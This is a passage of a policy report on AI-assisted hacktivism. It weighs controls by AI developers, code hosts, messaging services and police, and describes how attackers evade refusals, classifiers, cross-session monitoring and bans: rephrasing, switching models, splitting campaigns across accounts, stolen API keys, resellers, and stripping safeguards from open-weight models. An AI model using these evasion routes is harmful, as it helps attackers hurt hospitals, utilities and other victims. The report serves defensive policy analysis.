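State C did not know about the attack while it was happening, so it probably broke no duty to prevent it. B could send C the evidence and ask for an arrest. If C refused to investigate and the volunteer attacked again, B would have a much stronger legal case against C, at least among countries that accept the duty.

Whatever the volunteer intended, they have ignored the Red Cross rule on limiting harm to civilians and damaged a hospital's systems. A war crimes prosecutor would normally have to prove that the volunteer meant to attack the hospital or knew it would be harmed, which is difficult because the agent acted independently. A prosecutor in C could more easily bring charges for computer crime, and perhaps for the death. B might argue that the volunteer had joined the fighting and become a lawful target, but firing a missile into C would be an attack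 on a neutral country.

B's leaders would have to respond before they knew most of this. On the first morning, they would know that a patient had died and that a minister had offered congratulations, but they would have no way to know that the volunteer had been asleep. A might be found not legally responsible months later, but B could already have retaliated by then.

### Gaps in European rules

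Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that the European Union wrote its many rules for human operators and predictable software. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, does not treat agents as a separate category. It also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it could leave out the most serious state-run hacking agents. Certification has a similar weakness, because an agent that passes a test may behave differently once someone connects it to new tools.

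They also point out that it can be hard to find the person responsible for an agent. About 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agent accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, an average of nearly 90 agents each. They recommend that organisations using agents monitor them as they run, log their actions and be able to suspend them. They also say that governments should agree not to let autonomous systems attack hospitals, other critical civilian infrastructure or the systems that control nuclear weapons, and that high-risk uses should need political approval.

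These measures would help most with agents that companies and governments run openly. They could prevent another accident like the Medicare breach and would make it easier to hold a state responsible for its own agents. But hacktivists using downloaded models won't apply for certification or keep logs for a regulator. Csernatoni and Pawlak note that attackers also depend on services they do not own, including AI models, cloud computing, hosting and payments, and they want clear legal powers to cut off hostile users. They also call for targeted support for hospitals, local authorities and small utilities, which have the fewest technical staff and the least backup equipment. A hospital that can keep working without its main computer system is less likely to lose a patient in an attack, so its government faces less pressure to retaliate.

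## What AI developers can do

The developer of a commercial AI model can refuse a hacktivist's request, study an account's activity over several weeks, or close the account. It can do much less when hacktivists use somebody else's account, and it can do none of these things when they run a downloaded model themselves.

### Controls at each stage

The table lists the main controls in roughly the order in which a hacktivist group would meet them.

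| Control | When it acts | Effect on a loose hacktivist group |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a model | Before public release | Keeps the model from the whole group until the developer widens access or a rival catches up |
| Refusal training | Before release, with effects on every answer | Slows beginners most; determined members rephrase the request or change models |
| Identity checks and trusted access | When someone asks for stronger cyber abilities | Keep out anonymous members, but not one with a real job in security |
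| Classifiers | At each request and answer | Block obvious attacks but struggle with work that defenders also do |
| Monitoring across sessions | Over days or weeks | Can reveal a campaign, unless members split it between accounts |
| Account bans | After the developer detects misuse | Remove one member and leave the others |

In refusal training, the developer rewards a model for declining harmful requests. This makes refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The Russian-speaking operator whom Anthropic removed in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The refusal may have protected those people, but the operation continued.

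A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The developer can update it without retraining the main model. According to Cycode, a software security company in Anthropic's trusted access programme, Anthropic's classifiers block everyone from activities with almost no defensive use, such as writing ransomware. They also block high-risk work that defenders need to do, such as exploiting a flaw to show that it is real, but Anthropic can lift that block for people it has checked.

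### The difficulty of judging a single request

In AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter for security practitioners, a defender whom Anthropic had not checked describes studying a worm that targeted Claude Code users. The defender asked Claude Code to explain how part of the worm stole login tokens. Claude Code refused and pointed the defender to the access programme. A criminal who wanted to copy the worm might have sent the same request.

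Even an accurate classifier will block many legitimate requests, because attackers send only a small share of security requests. Suppose a model receives a million security requests a day, 1,000 of them from attackers. A classifier that catches 95% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would block 950 harmful requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so more than nine in ten blocked requests would be legitimate.

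Trusted access reduces this problem. If nine-tenths of the legitimate requests came from people the developer had already checked and exempted, the classifier would wrongly block only 999 legitimate requests, and about half of all blocked requests would be harmful. The developer could then apply a stricter filter to everyone else, including hacktivists, without driving away as many customers.

### Monitoring and bans against a group

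Investigators learn much more from a month of activity than from one request. A paid security tester usually works on a few systems that belong to clients. Someone who attacks a political party, then its newspaper, then the company that stores its membership list probably doesn't have their permission. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the team's usual process, which is to detect suspicious activity, investigate it, identify who is responsible if the evidence allows, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve the classifiers. Google also disables malicious accounts on its Gemini models.

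A loose group can unintentionally make misuse harder to detect. If one member looks for weak websites, a second writes code and a third sorts stolen files, the developer may see what look like three unrelated people, each doing something fairly ordinary. Members may also use models from different companies, as the attacker in Mexico did, so that no single developer sees the whole campaign. Developers can look for accounts interested in the same obscure targets and share what they find with each other.

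Bans have a similar weakness. If ten members have their own accounts and the developer has a 90% chance of catching each one, its chance of catching all ten is 35% (0.9¹⁰). Finding one account often helps investigators find others that share a server or a payment card, so the real chance could be higher. But the group may lose little work even when a member loses access, because frameworks such as ARTEX keep the record of an attack outside the model. Another member can connect a new account and continue.

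Banning an insider at a security company ends their access, because they have only one verified identity. A state can get around a ban by paying for new accounts, false documents and its own hardware. Hacktivist groups can rarely afford those, but a group with hundreds of volunteers can open accounts using their real names and phone numbers.

### Terms of the trusted access programmes

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. They need a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days.

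Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owners' permission, and allows up to 75 users. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must show that it has existed for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers and has done recent work for clients. Specialized Access allows up to 25 users and covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

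In every tier, Anthropic still forbids denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, mass destruction of data, extortion and election interference. It also requires members to let it keep their data, with limited exemptions, so that it can look for misuse.

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* sets out a similar arrangement, with standard safeguards for most users, fewer refusals for verified defenders and a specialised cyber model for a smaller group who test systems with permission. OpenAI wrote these levels for its GPT-5.5 models, which newer models have since overtaken. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to verify more about themselves. The contract makes customers responsible for everything anyone does with their approved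 accounts and keys, and bars them from sharing or reselling access without OpenAI's written consent. OpenAI says it doesn't expect these checks to prevent all misuse.

*Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced Google's Fairwind Program in September. The program offers cyber defence tools to governments and trusted partners, and Google also uses it to release models in stages. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that selected defenders received Gemini 4 Argon first.

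These checks should work better against hacktivists than against states. An intelligence service can set up a company and wait a year before applying, but an anonymous Telegram group has no business registration, accreditation or client references. Its best route is through a member who works in security and joins Defense Access under their own name. That person would risk their career and perhaps prison, because Anthropic would know who they were and have a record of what they did. But a group needs only one such member, who could pass findings to the rest.

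### Evidence from misuse cases

In the cyber cases that Anthropic reported, attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not the more capable Fable or Mythos. The only misuse case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model was illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on a stronger model's answers.

This is encouraging and may mean the classifiers worked, but there are other possible explanations. Mythos was available to few people, so few attackers had a chance to misuse it. Some attackers may have misused the models without Anthropic noticing, and others may not have needed them.

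GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, stole API keys from an AI company and then attacked about 30 others in roughly four days. It wanted a better model and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but all of them failed. Withholding the model worked against a capable and persistent group, so it would probably work against most hacktivists too.

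It would not have prevented the worst hacktivist case so far, though, because GTG-50029 used models that were already on sale. Refusals by ordinary commercial models seem to matter, since they pushed BOSSAI's operator towards weaker local ones. Developers who want to limit hacktivism therefore need good safeguards on their everyday models as well as their best ones.

### Stolen keys and resellers

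Identity checks help little when a stolen API key makes an attacker look like a paying customer. Affiliates of ShinyHunters used one victim's key to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

Fraudulent resellers also make it difficult for developers to follow any one user. They offer cheap access to a leading model and route many customers' requests through stolen accounts, replacing each account when it stops working. The developer then sees requests from many different people under one account holder's name.

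GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised discounted Claude access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole their Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. An attacker could therefore end up hiding behind the account of someone who only wanted a discount. Hacktivists who buy from such a reseller could likewise have their passwords stolen and used by others, and get a weaker model than they paid for.

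Anthropic advises organisations to protect AI keys as carefully as the credentials for their live systems, and to buy access only through authorised channels. Keys often leak because people leave them in public code or in an app. One French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate searched 1.8 million Android apps for such secrets. Owners can also set a spending limit for each key and check their bills, where an attack that runs agents for weeks is likely to show up.

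Developers can search public code for their customers' API keys and cancel any they find. They can also warn a customer whose usage suddenly changes, for example if a dentist's booking service starts scanning political parties' websites. Banning that customer would punish the victim of a stolen key, so it is better to cancel the key and help the customer replace it.

Short-lived keys reduce the damage further. In Defense Access, Anthropic currently requires members to replace keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will not allow API keys at all. It recommends a system in which a program proves its identity and receives a temporary credential.

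Shorter expiry times reduce the number of working keys a hacktivist has at once. Suppose a hacktivist finds two working keys a day. If each stays valid for another 60 days, the hacktivist will have about 120 at any time. If keys expire after seven days and the hacktivist finds each at a random point in its life, each key will have 3.5 days left on average, and the hacktivist will have about seven at any time. The hacktivist could still run a campaign with seven keys, but would have to keep finding new ones. However, the rule applies only to members of the programme, and GTG-50029 could use any customer's exposed key.

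### Open-weight models

A developer gives up most of its controls when it publishes a model's files. AISI notes that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model. The model keeps its refusal training, but people who have the files can often remove it easily.

Z.ai, a Chinese company, tried to add some protection to its open-weight model GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the files for two weeks in August and gave selected security partners access first. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai also screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Users who run the model themselves can leave out the screening and monitoring.

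*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues published this for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but others found similar weaknesses in the previous version, GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping agents develop exploits. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it received, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

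Controls on commercial models therefore delay hacktivists, and the length of the delay depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag in cyber ability at six to seven months, based on scores from its cyber index (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

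Epoch appears to have counted back from October. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, so counting from release to release gives a lag of about four or five months, consistent with AISI's July estimate of four to seven. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the lag has broadly held since then. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer published the files in November, matched a Claude model from June on three new cyber ranges.

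### What defenders can do with six months

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April is the clearest example of giving defenders a head start. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to the model, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. However, finding a vulnerability protects users only once the software's maker has written a fix and they have installed it.

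Suppose a fix takes 90 days to write and most users take another 60 days to install it. If an equally capable open-weight model arrives after 195 days, defenders must find a flaw in the first 45 days for most users to be protected in time. If they find flaws at a steady rate over the 195 days, only 23% will be fixed in time. Cutting installation to ten days would raise the share to 49%. If the model arrived after 120 days instead, no flaws would be fixed in time with the 60-day installation, and about one in six would be with the ten-day installation. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that installing updates faster can help as much as delaying the arrival of an equally capable open-weight model by several months.

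Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) tested this on Firefox, which has more than 200 million users. GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users to build working attacks on six versions. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put the cost at about $1,000 per version. A single volunteer might not pay that, but a group could split the cost and share the working attack.

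A village water utility will probably never get early access to a restricted model, so it benefits only if its suppliers do and someone installs their updates. Z.ai argues that advanced tools should be open to small security teams and people who maintain free software, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. In the meantime, the utility can, without using AI, replace equipment that no longer receives updates.

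Google's recent delays have been much shorter than six months. Mantell and Stewart report that it released Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google had also opened its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to paying developers and businesses by 10 November. Two weeks is enough time to fix an urgent flaw in a major product, but not to install the fix on most of the world's machines. Once a model is released, the public depends on its safeguards, which may hold until open-weight models catch up.

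Some experts think the danger from open-weight models is smaller than these delays imply. Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that even an open release of Mythos in April would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month with little visible effect. After a run of serious vulnerabilities in October, he largely stood by this view but admitted he was nervous about it. He also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, the attacker still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

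A quiet month is fairly weak evidence, because attackers need time to build a new model into their tools. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported began in September, just after GLM-5.3's files came out. ARTEX had also appeared that summer, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the model. Lambert's view still fits the NCSC's finding that the attacks used familiar weaknesses.

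### Whether motive should count

OpenAI defines cyber abuse largely by whether someone had permission, and makes no exception for a good cause. Its rules would therefore treat the Cyber Partisans, who attack a government that imprisons its opponents, like any other intruder. Anthropic's rules make no such exception either, and the influence operations it has shut down include one by an exiled opposition movement.

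People who want an exception for dissidents can argue that permission is a poor test when only the government whose abuses the dissidents want to expose could give it. The dissidents may have no fair court or free election to turn to. A rule that ignores motive also restricts them more than a repressive state, since the state has police and paid hackers, while they may have little more than a commercial AI account.

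Developers already make political judgements. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for rejecting applicants, including the laws of the country they operate in and the risk that someone could force them to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. If it can judge that a police force is too likely to misuse a model, it could presumably also judge that a dissident group deserves access.

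A single rule against helping with offensive hacking makes sense partly because developers would struggle to check whether an exception was justified. Anyone can claim to be a dissident, and a front persona would do so convincingly. GTG-50029 probably also believed that exposing political opponents was justified. To make exceptions, a company would have to decide which governments are bad enough, whether the person is who they claim to be, and whether an attack on a railway will strand passengers or delay an ambulance. If it decided wrongly, people who had no part in the dispute would suffer. The target government might also see the company's help as an attack by the company's home country. OpenAI applies its ban on offensive operations even to governments in its trusted access programme, which makes it easier to defend refusing everyone else.

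The single rule seems right for break-ins, because an exception would depend on facts that a developer can't establish from an account's activity. Motive should matter more in deciding what to do after a ban. Anthropic shares information about misuse with authorities where it thinks this is appropriate, and a developer may have a lot to share from identity checks and stored data. Dissidents could go to prison if the government they oppose learns their names, which is much worse than losing an account. A developer can close the account without telling that government anything, and should resist its demands for the records.

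Developers can also help dissidents protect themselves. OpenAI's contract allows defensive and privacy-protective work, which seems to cover checking a phone for spyware or securing a group's messages. Developers can offer this kind of help without deciding whether a particular government deserves to be hacked.

### Legal duties on cyber risk

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists cyberattacks among four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. This category covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including cases where a model makes them much easier for people with little skill. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to test their models, set limits on acceptable risk, add safeguards, protect the model's files from theft and report serious incidents. If a model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,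 they must file a first report within two days.

Signing is voluntary, but developers must still meet the AI Act's underlying duties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act exempts many open-weight models from some paperwork, but not the most capable ones.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack by a model meets that definition only if it happens without meaningful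 human oversight.

Most hacktivism falls far below those limits. GTG-50029 chose the targets and stole political data, but nobody has reported any deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The EU rules may come closer to covering such attacks, because they also count some violations of fundamental rights as serious incidents, and stealing data about people's political opinions might qualify. None of these laws sets detailed rules for how customers should store their API keys. No Chinese company originally signed the EU code, although the Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market. A regulator could fine such a developer but could not recall model files people had already downloaded.

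## What code hosts, messaging services and police can do

Hacktivists who run a downloaded model no longer depend on its developer, but they still depend on other people's services. They need attack software and servers, usually somewhere to recruit and boast, and sometimes a way to pay volunteers.

| Need | Who can cut it off | What usually happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Attack software | Its maintainer, or the site that hosts the code | People who already have copies keep and share them |
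| A channel for recruiting and publicity | The messaging service | The group opens a new channel and has to rebuild its following |
| Servers, and proxies that hide where traffic comes from | Hosting companies, network providers, police with a court order | Attacks stop until the group rents replacements |
| Payments | Cryptocurrency exchanges and banks | Paid volunteers may leave, while unpaid ones can carry on |

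NoName057(16) uses all of these because its attacks need many participants. GTG-50029 worked alone, so it had nobody to recruit or pay. If agents let more hacktivists work alone, controls on channels and payments will matter less.

### ARTEX after its removal

A developer who uses the name Autumn-27 and writes in Chinese published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026. Attackers were using it by August, according to an FBI notice of 13 November summarised in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026). The developer took it down on 8 October after reports of abuse. In *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) reports that Autumn-27 denied any part in the attacks, said they ran "entirely counter to my original intent" and announced that ARTEX would become closed-source.

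An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. By 24 November it had nearly 18,500 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. The original had received at most 2,000 in its first ten weeks. The translation also had more than 6,900 forks, which are copies that other users make in their own accounts.

The security company Intezer measured the spread by counting ARTEX's web consoles, the pages from which operators run it. Every version shows the same small icon, so anyone can find the consoles that are open to the internet. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that Intezer found 8,427 consoles between 1 June and 24 November, and that 7,596 of them, or 90%, first appeared after the removal. Fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after the removal.

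These figures show that the removal did not stop ARTEX from spreading, though it may still have helped. Many consoles belong to researchers and professional testers, who had good reason to install ARTEX once it was in the news. Intezer counted internet addresses, so a console that moved to a new server counted twice. Half of the addresses were reachable for eight days or less, and about 4,200 were online in the final week. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported in early November that at least a tenth of some 1,400 exposed consoles sat alongside other malicious tools. That is a minimum for the share in criminal or hostile hands, but nobody has a good estimate of the true share or of how many operators are hacktivists.

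Nobody knows how many consoles there would have been without the removal. Growth was already speeding up. Intezer found 831 consoles from before 8 October, and given the low numbers in August, most of them must have appeared in the five or six weeks before that date. If 300 were new in the final week and the rate was doubling every two weeks, it would have reached 2,400 a week six weeks later, about twice what Intezer saw. But if growth was about to slow anyway, the removal might have made no difference, or the publicity might have led to more consoles.

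The removal came too late to keep the code private, but it may still limit how quickly ARTEX improves, because the copies now depend on whoever chooses to maintain them. A paid version, ARTEX PRO, is also circulating.

In a November notice, the FBI described to defenders how the ARTEX framework behaves and warned that it lets people with minimal expertise attack several organisations at once. The FBI also found that operators mostly connected it to DeepSeek's cheaper models, which did not visibly resist requests presented as security testing. On 5 December, the FBI issued a second warning with more signs to look for and a list of addresses that attackers had used. Such warnings help potential victims but can't remove the code from circulation.

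### CyberStrikeAI and the dispute over public tools

The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI, another framework CISA has named, in late September 2026. On 26 November it withdrew the free version because attackers were using it, and said that only verified enterprises would get its closed replacement. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the project had more than 1,300 forks by then and that independent copies are still online.

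ThreatBook could offer honest users a replacement and check who they were, which would be hard for a single anonymous developer. It also profits if testers who used the free tool now have to buy the paid one. It is too early to see any effect on attacks.

Criminals also get hold of closed tools. For years they used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for security testers, even though its owner, Fortra, vets buyers. Fortra, Microsoft and several police forces pursued the servers running those copies, and Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of pirated copies it could see had fallen by 80% in two years. That is more encouraging than the ARTEX figures, but hosting companies could safely shut down any pirated copy they found because every one was illegal. Testers and attackers can legally run the same free copy of ARTEX and differ only in how they use it.

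The main argument for keeping these frameworks public is that defenders need them. The FBI now recommends automated testing, because occasional tests by people show only how well a network resists attackers who work at human speed. A large bank can buy a closed product for this, but a charity or village water utility probably can't, and it may not count as a "verified enterprise" even if it could. Public code also helps people who study attacks. Intezer could count the consoles because they share an icon, and the security company ReversingLabs compared 184 versions from 11 forks to learn how they behave. If attackers moved to private frameworks, defenders would have less to study.

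*I'm not going to remove the repository* (Cox, 2026) reports that several people still distribute ARTEX on GitHub, and its title quotes one of them. Ease of access matters for beginners, even though deleting one copy among thousands changes very little. A volunteer who finds a popular, translated copy on the first page of search results can start that evening, while one who has to get it from a stranger on a forum may give up or install malware instead. ThreatBook has warned people to question the safety of unofficial copies.

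GitHub's rules allow software that can be used for both attack and defence, and the company mainly intervenes when someone uses its site to deliver an attack. It could go a little further by removing the most popular copies of a framework that attackers are using widely, while letting researchers apply for access. This would inconvenience some honest testers and would not affect anyone who already had the code. It seems worth doing in the first days after abuse comes to light, but much less so once the framework has been forked 6,900 times.

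Developers can also add checks to their tools before publishing them. Some online scanners make users prove that they control a website, for instance by placing a file on it, before scanning it. Anyone who can program could delete such a check from open-source code, and an AI coding assistant could do it for someone who can't. The check would therefore stop only the least determined people, who include many hacktivist volunteers.

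### Bans on Telegram

Messaging services can take away a group's audience. In 2023 Telegram suspended the main channel of Anonymous Sudan, which had about 120,000 users. *Anonymous Sudan launched a DDoS attack against Telegram* (Paganini, 2023) reports that the group responded by attacking Telegram, and that researchers suspected the ban was for using automated accounts, not for hacking. The group soon had a new channel, and in November it claimed responsibility for an attack that disrupted ChatGPT.

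Telegram now acts on a far larger scale. Check Point's *Telegram’s Crackdown in 2026 and Why Cyber Criminals Are Still Winning* (2026) reports that the service blocked more than 43.5 million channels and groups in 2025, but finds that criminal communities there were adapting rather than shrinking. A Kaspersky analyst quoted in Security MEA's *Kaspersky Finds Telegram Crackdown Squeezes Cybercriminal Networks* is more hopeful, saying that operators can no longer count on a stable presence and that some are starting to move elsewhere.

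Both companies were describing criminals, who need a stable shop more than a large audience. Hacktivists can do without a shop, but most of them gain little from an attack that nobody hears about. If a tenth of Anonymous Sudan's 120,000 users had followed it to its new channel, it would have kept 12,000, enough to find volunteers but much less impressive to journalists.

Research on jihadist groups suggests how bans could work better. *How Telegram disruption impacts jihadist platform migration*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, concludes that takedowns are effective when they are coordinated, sustained and combined with offline policing. Its main example is a joint action against jihadist channels in 2019. Telegram's ban on Anonymous Sudan was a single act by one company, so the group's return is not surprising.

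Bans may help most against hack-and-leak operations. In August 2025 Telegram blocked BlackMirror, a channel that published Russian officials' private correspondence and offered to remove it for money. Meduza's *Telegram blocks hacker group leaking and selling Russian officials private correspondence* (2025) reports that Telegram even deleted posts that users had saved or forwarded to private chats. No code host achieved a comparable removal of ARTEX. Telegram can't delete files that people have moved elsewhere, and GTG-50029's search engine was on the dark web. With personal data, though, each deleted copy reduces the number of people who will come across it.

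That much control over private chats is also dangerous. Some of BlackMirror's leaks may have exposed real wrongdoing, and nobody outside Telegram could review the decision. Mass enforcement also affects ordinary users, such as the free software website It's FOSS, which lost its community group. A service that blocks tens of millions of channels a year needs a working appeals process, because even a 1% error rate would mean more than 400,000 wrongful bans.

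### Operation Eastwood

Twelve countries took part in Operation Eastwood against NoName057(16) in July 2025, the best-measured police action against a hacktivist group so far. Eurojust's *Hacktivist group responsible for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in Europe taken down* (2025) reports that the authorities disrupted more than 100 servers and issued seven arrest warrants, most of them from Germany. They also warned 1,100 supporters and 17 administrators that they could face criminal charges. Police searched 24 homes and made two arrests, one in France and one in Spain, according to Recorded Future's *Anatomy of DDoSia* (2025).

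The group recovered within a week. *Operation Eastwood*, a report by Imperva, which sells DDoS protection, counted the websites on the group's published target lists. The group listed about ten sites a day in the month before the operation, none from 18 to 22 July, and about 18 a day from 23 July to 24 August. Compared with the earlier rate, the five-day pause kept about 50 sites off the lists, and the next 33 days added about 260 extra.

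The rise in attacks doesn't show that the police caused more attacks than they prevented. Some of it was probably revenge, since NoName057(16) called its new campaign "Time of Retribution" and aimed almost half of it at Germany. But the group had also formed new alliances, and other attackers were busier that month too. DigiCert's *Vercara DDoS Analysis Report* (2025) counted 50% more attacks on its platform in August than in July, from all sources. Imperva's count also stops after a month, when the group may still have been trying to show that the police hadn't stopped it.

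The way NoName057(16) runs its servers helps explain its quick recovery. Recorded Future found that the outer servers, which send targets to volunteers' computers, lasted only nine days on average before the group replaced them. A second layer of servers accepts connections only from the outer ones, which makes it harder to find. The police were therefore partly seizing equipment that the group already replaced routinely. Clowser reported in a presentation for Recorded Future that new servers came online on the day the operation ended.

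Longer-term figures are hard to compare because the sources count targets differently. Recorded Future counted an average of 50 targets a day before the operation, while SOCRadar counted 160 different domains in one week in January and February 2026. A site that the group attacked all week would count once in SOCRadar's total but every day in Recorded Future's average. The two rates would be the same if each domain stayed on the list for a little over two days. The figures show no lasting fall, but they don't rule out a modest one.

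Police have repeatedly closed websites that sell DDoS attacks. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) found a statistically significant drop in attacks after one large international takedown, but it lasted at most about six weeks. Part of the initial drop may have been the usual Christmas lull. *The Age of DDoScovery* (2024), which compared data from companies and universities, found no clear effect from two takedowns.

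Even a lull of days or weeks is useful if the police can time it. An operation in the week before an election or a summit could protect the websites that matter most then. In *How a Cyber Alliance Took Down Russian Cybercrime*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, expects Eastwood's success to be temporary unless allies keep up the pressure.

### Charges, sanctions and rewards

The suspected leaders of NoName057(16) live in Russia, which has not acted against groups that support it. Western governments have therefore used measures that work from abroad, such as sanctions and rewards for information. The US Treasury sanctioned two alleged members of Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR) in July 2024. In December 2025, when prosecutors announced charges over CARR's attacks on water systems, the State Department offered up to $2 million for information about people in CARR and up to $10 million for information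 about NoName057(16).

Sanctions alone did not stop CARR. Prosecutors say it attacked the Los Angeles meat plant four months after the Treasury imposed them. Freezing someone's American assets has little effect if they have none, and a group that rents cheap servers with cryptocurrency doesn't need a bank. The European Union's sanctions on NoName057(16), which are less than three weeks old, may do more to discourage European companies from serving the group than to punish its leaders.

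Charges have more effect on people who live in or travel to countries that cooperate with the United States. Another country extradited the defendant in the CARR case, a Ukrainian woman. In July 2026 Spanish police, with help from the FBI, arrested another alleged member, according to SC Media's *Suspected pro-Russia hacktivist arrested in Spain with FBI support* (2026). When they arrested the suspected NoName057(16) member in Burgos four months later, they also seized cryptocurrency wallets, according to Paganini's *Spain Stops NoName057(16) From Getting a Physical Foothold* (2026). The wallets may show who paid him and who else those people paid.

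Anonymous Sudan shows how much a few arrests can matter. The FBI disabled the group's main attack tool in March 2024, and prosecutors later charged two Sudanese brothers with running the group. If the prosecutors are right, the group depended on two people, even though it had 120,000 followers on Telegram.

Rewards work better against groups than individuals because they rely on persuading someone to inform. NoName057(16) has administrators, programmers and paid volunteers, any of whom might inform on the others for $10 million. A hacktivist who works alone with AI agents has no accomplices who could do so.

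### Spotting agents by their traffic

Hosting companies and network providers could in principle stop an attack in progress. The FBI lists several signs of an agent at work: it makes decisions faster than a person could, changes and retries failed requests almost at once, and uses new passwords as soon as it finds them. According to The Hacker News, ARTEX has also made sign-in attempts exactly one second apart, which no human would do.

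Different companies see different parts of an attack. The company that hosts the attacker's server can find an exposed ARTEX console and see how many organisations the server contacts. A network provider sees the volume and direction of traffic, but encryption usually hides the contents. The victim's hosting company is best placed to notice thousands of sign-in attempts, but only those aimed at its own customers.

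Blocking attackers by IP address is unreliable. Cloud companies reassign addresses, so one that an attacker used last week may now belong to someone unrelated to the attack, and the FBI advises organisations to check an address before they block it. ReversingLabs found that ARTEX agents replaced blocked addresses within minutes. Patterns of behaviour stay useful for longer because they carry over from one copy of a framework to the next.

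Hosts also have little time to act. Some ARTEX intrusions reached privileged access in less than three hours, so a host that answers abuse reports within a day will often be too late to prevent the damage. The FBI tells potential victims to automate basic steps, such as cancelling stolen passwords and isolating affected machines, and to have staff review them afterwards. Hosts could automate their own first response to abuse reports in a similar way, with staff review afterwards.

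Automatic suspension would disrupt the work of security testers, whose traffic looks much like an attacker's. A tester who loses a server halfway through a job may miss a client's deadline, and the client may go without a test that would have found a serious weakness. Labelling their traffic as authorised wouldn't be enough to distinguish testers, because attackers have started to label theirs the same way.

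Slowing down a suspicious customer is fairer than cutting them off. Storm-0940's agents made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. A host that limited unverified customers to 60 attempts a minute would stretch an hour of that activity to about 48 hours, giving defenders time to react. Security testers could get the limit lifted by showing a contract with the organisation they are testing. An attacker could spread the work across several hosts, but would then have to pay for and manage more servers.

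Some hosts will never cooperate, either because they are in countries that tolerate the attacks or because they sell hosting on the promise of ignoring complaints. Network providers can refuse to carry these hosts' traffic, but this also cuts off any honest customers the hosts have. Refusal is easier to justify for a host that ignores hundreds of documented complaints than for a cheap provider with a slow abuse team.

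### Casual volunteers and committed individuals

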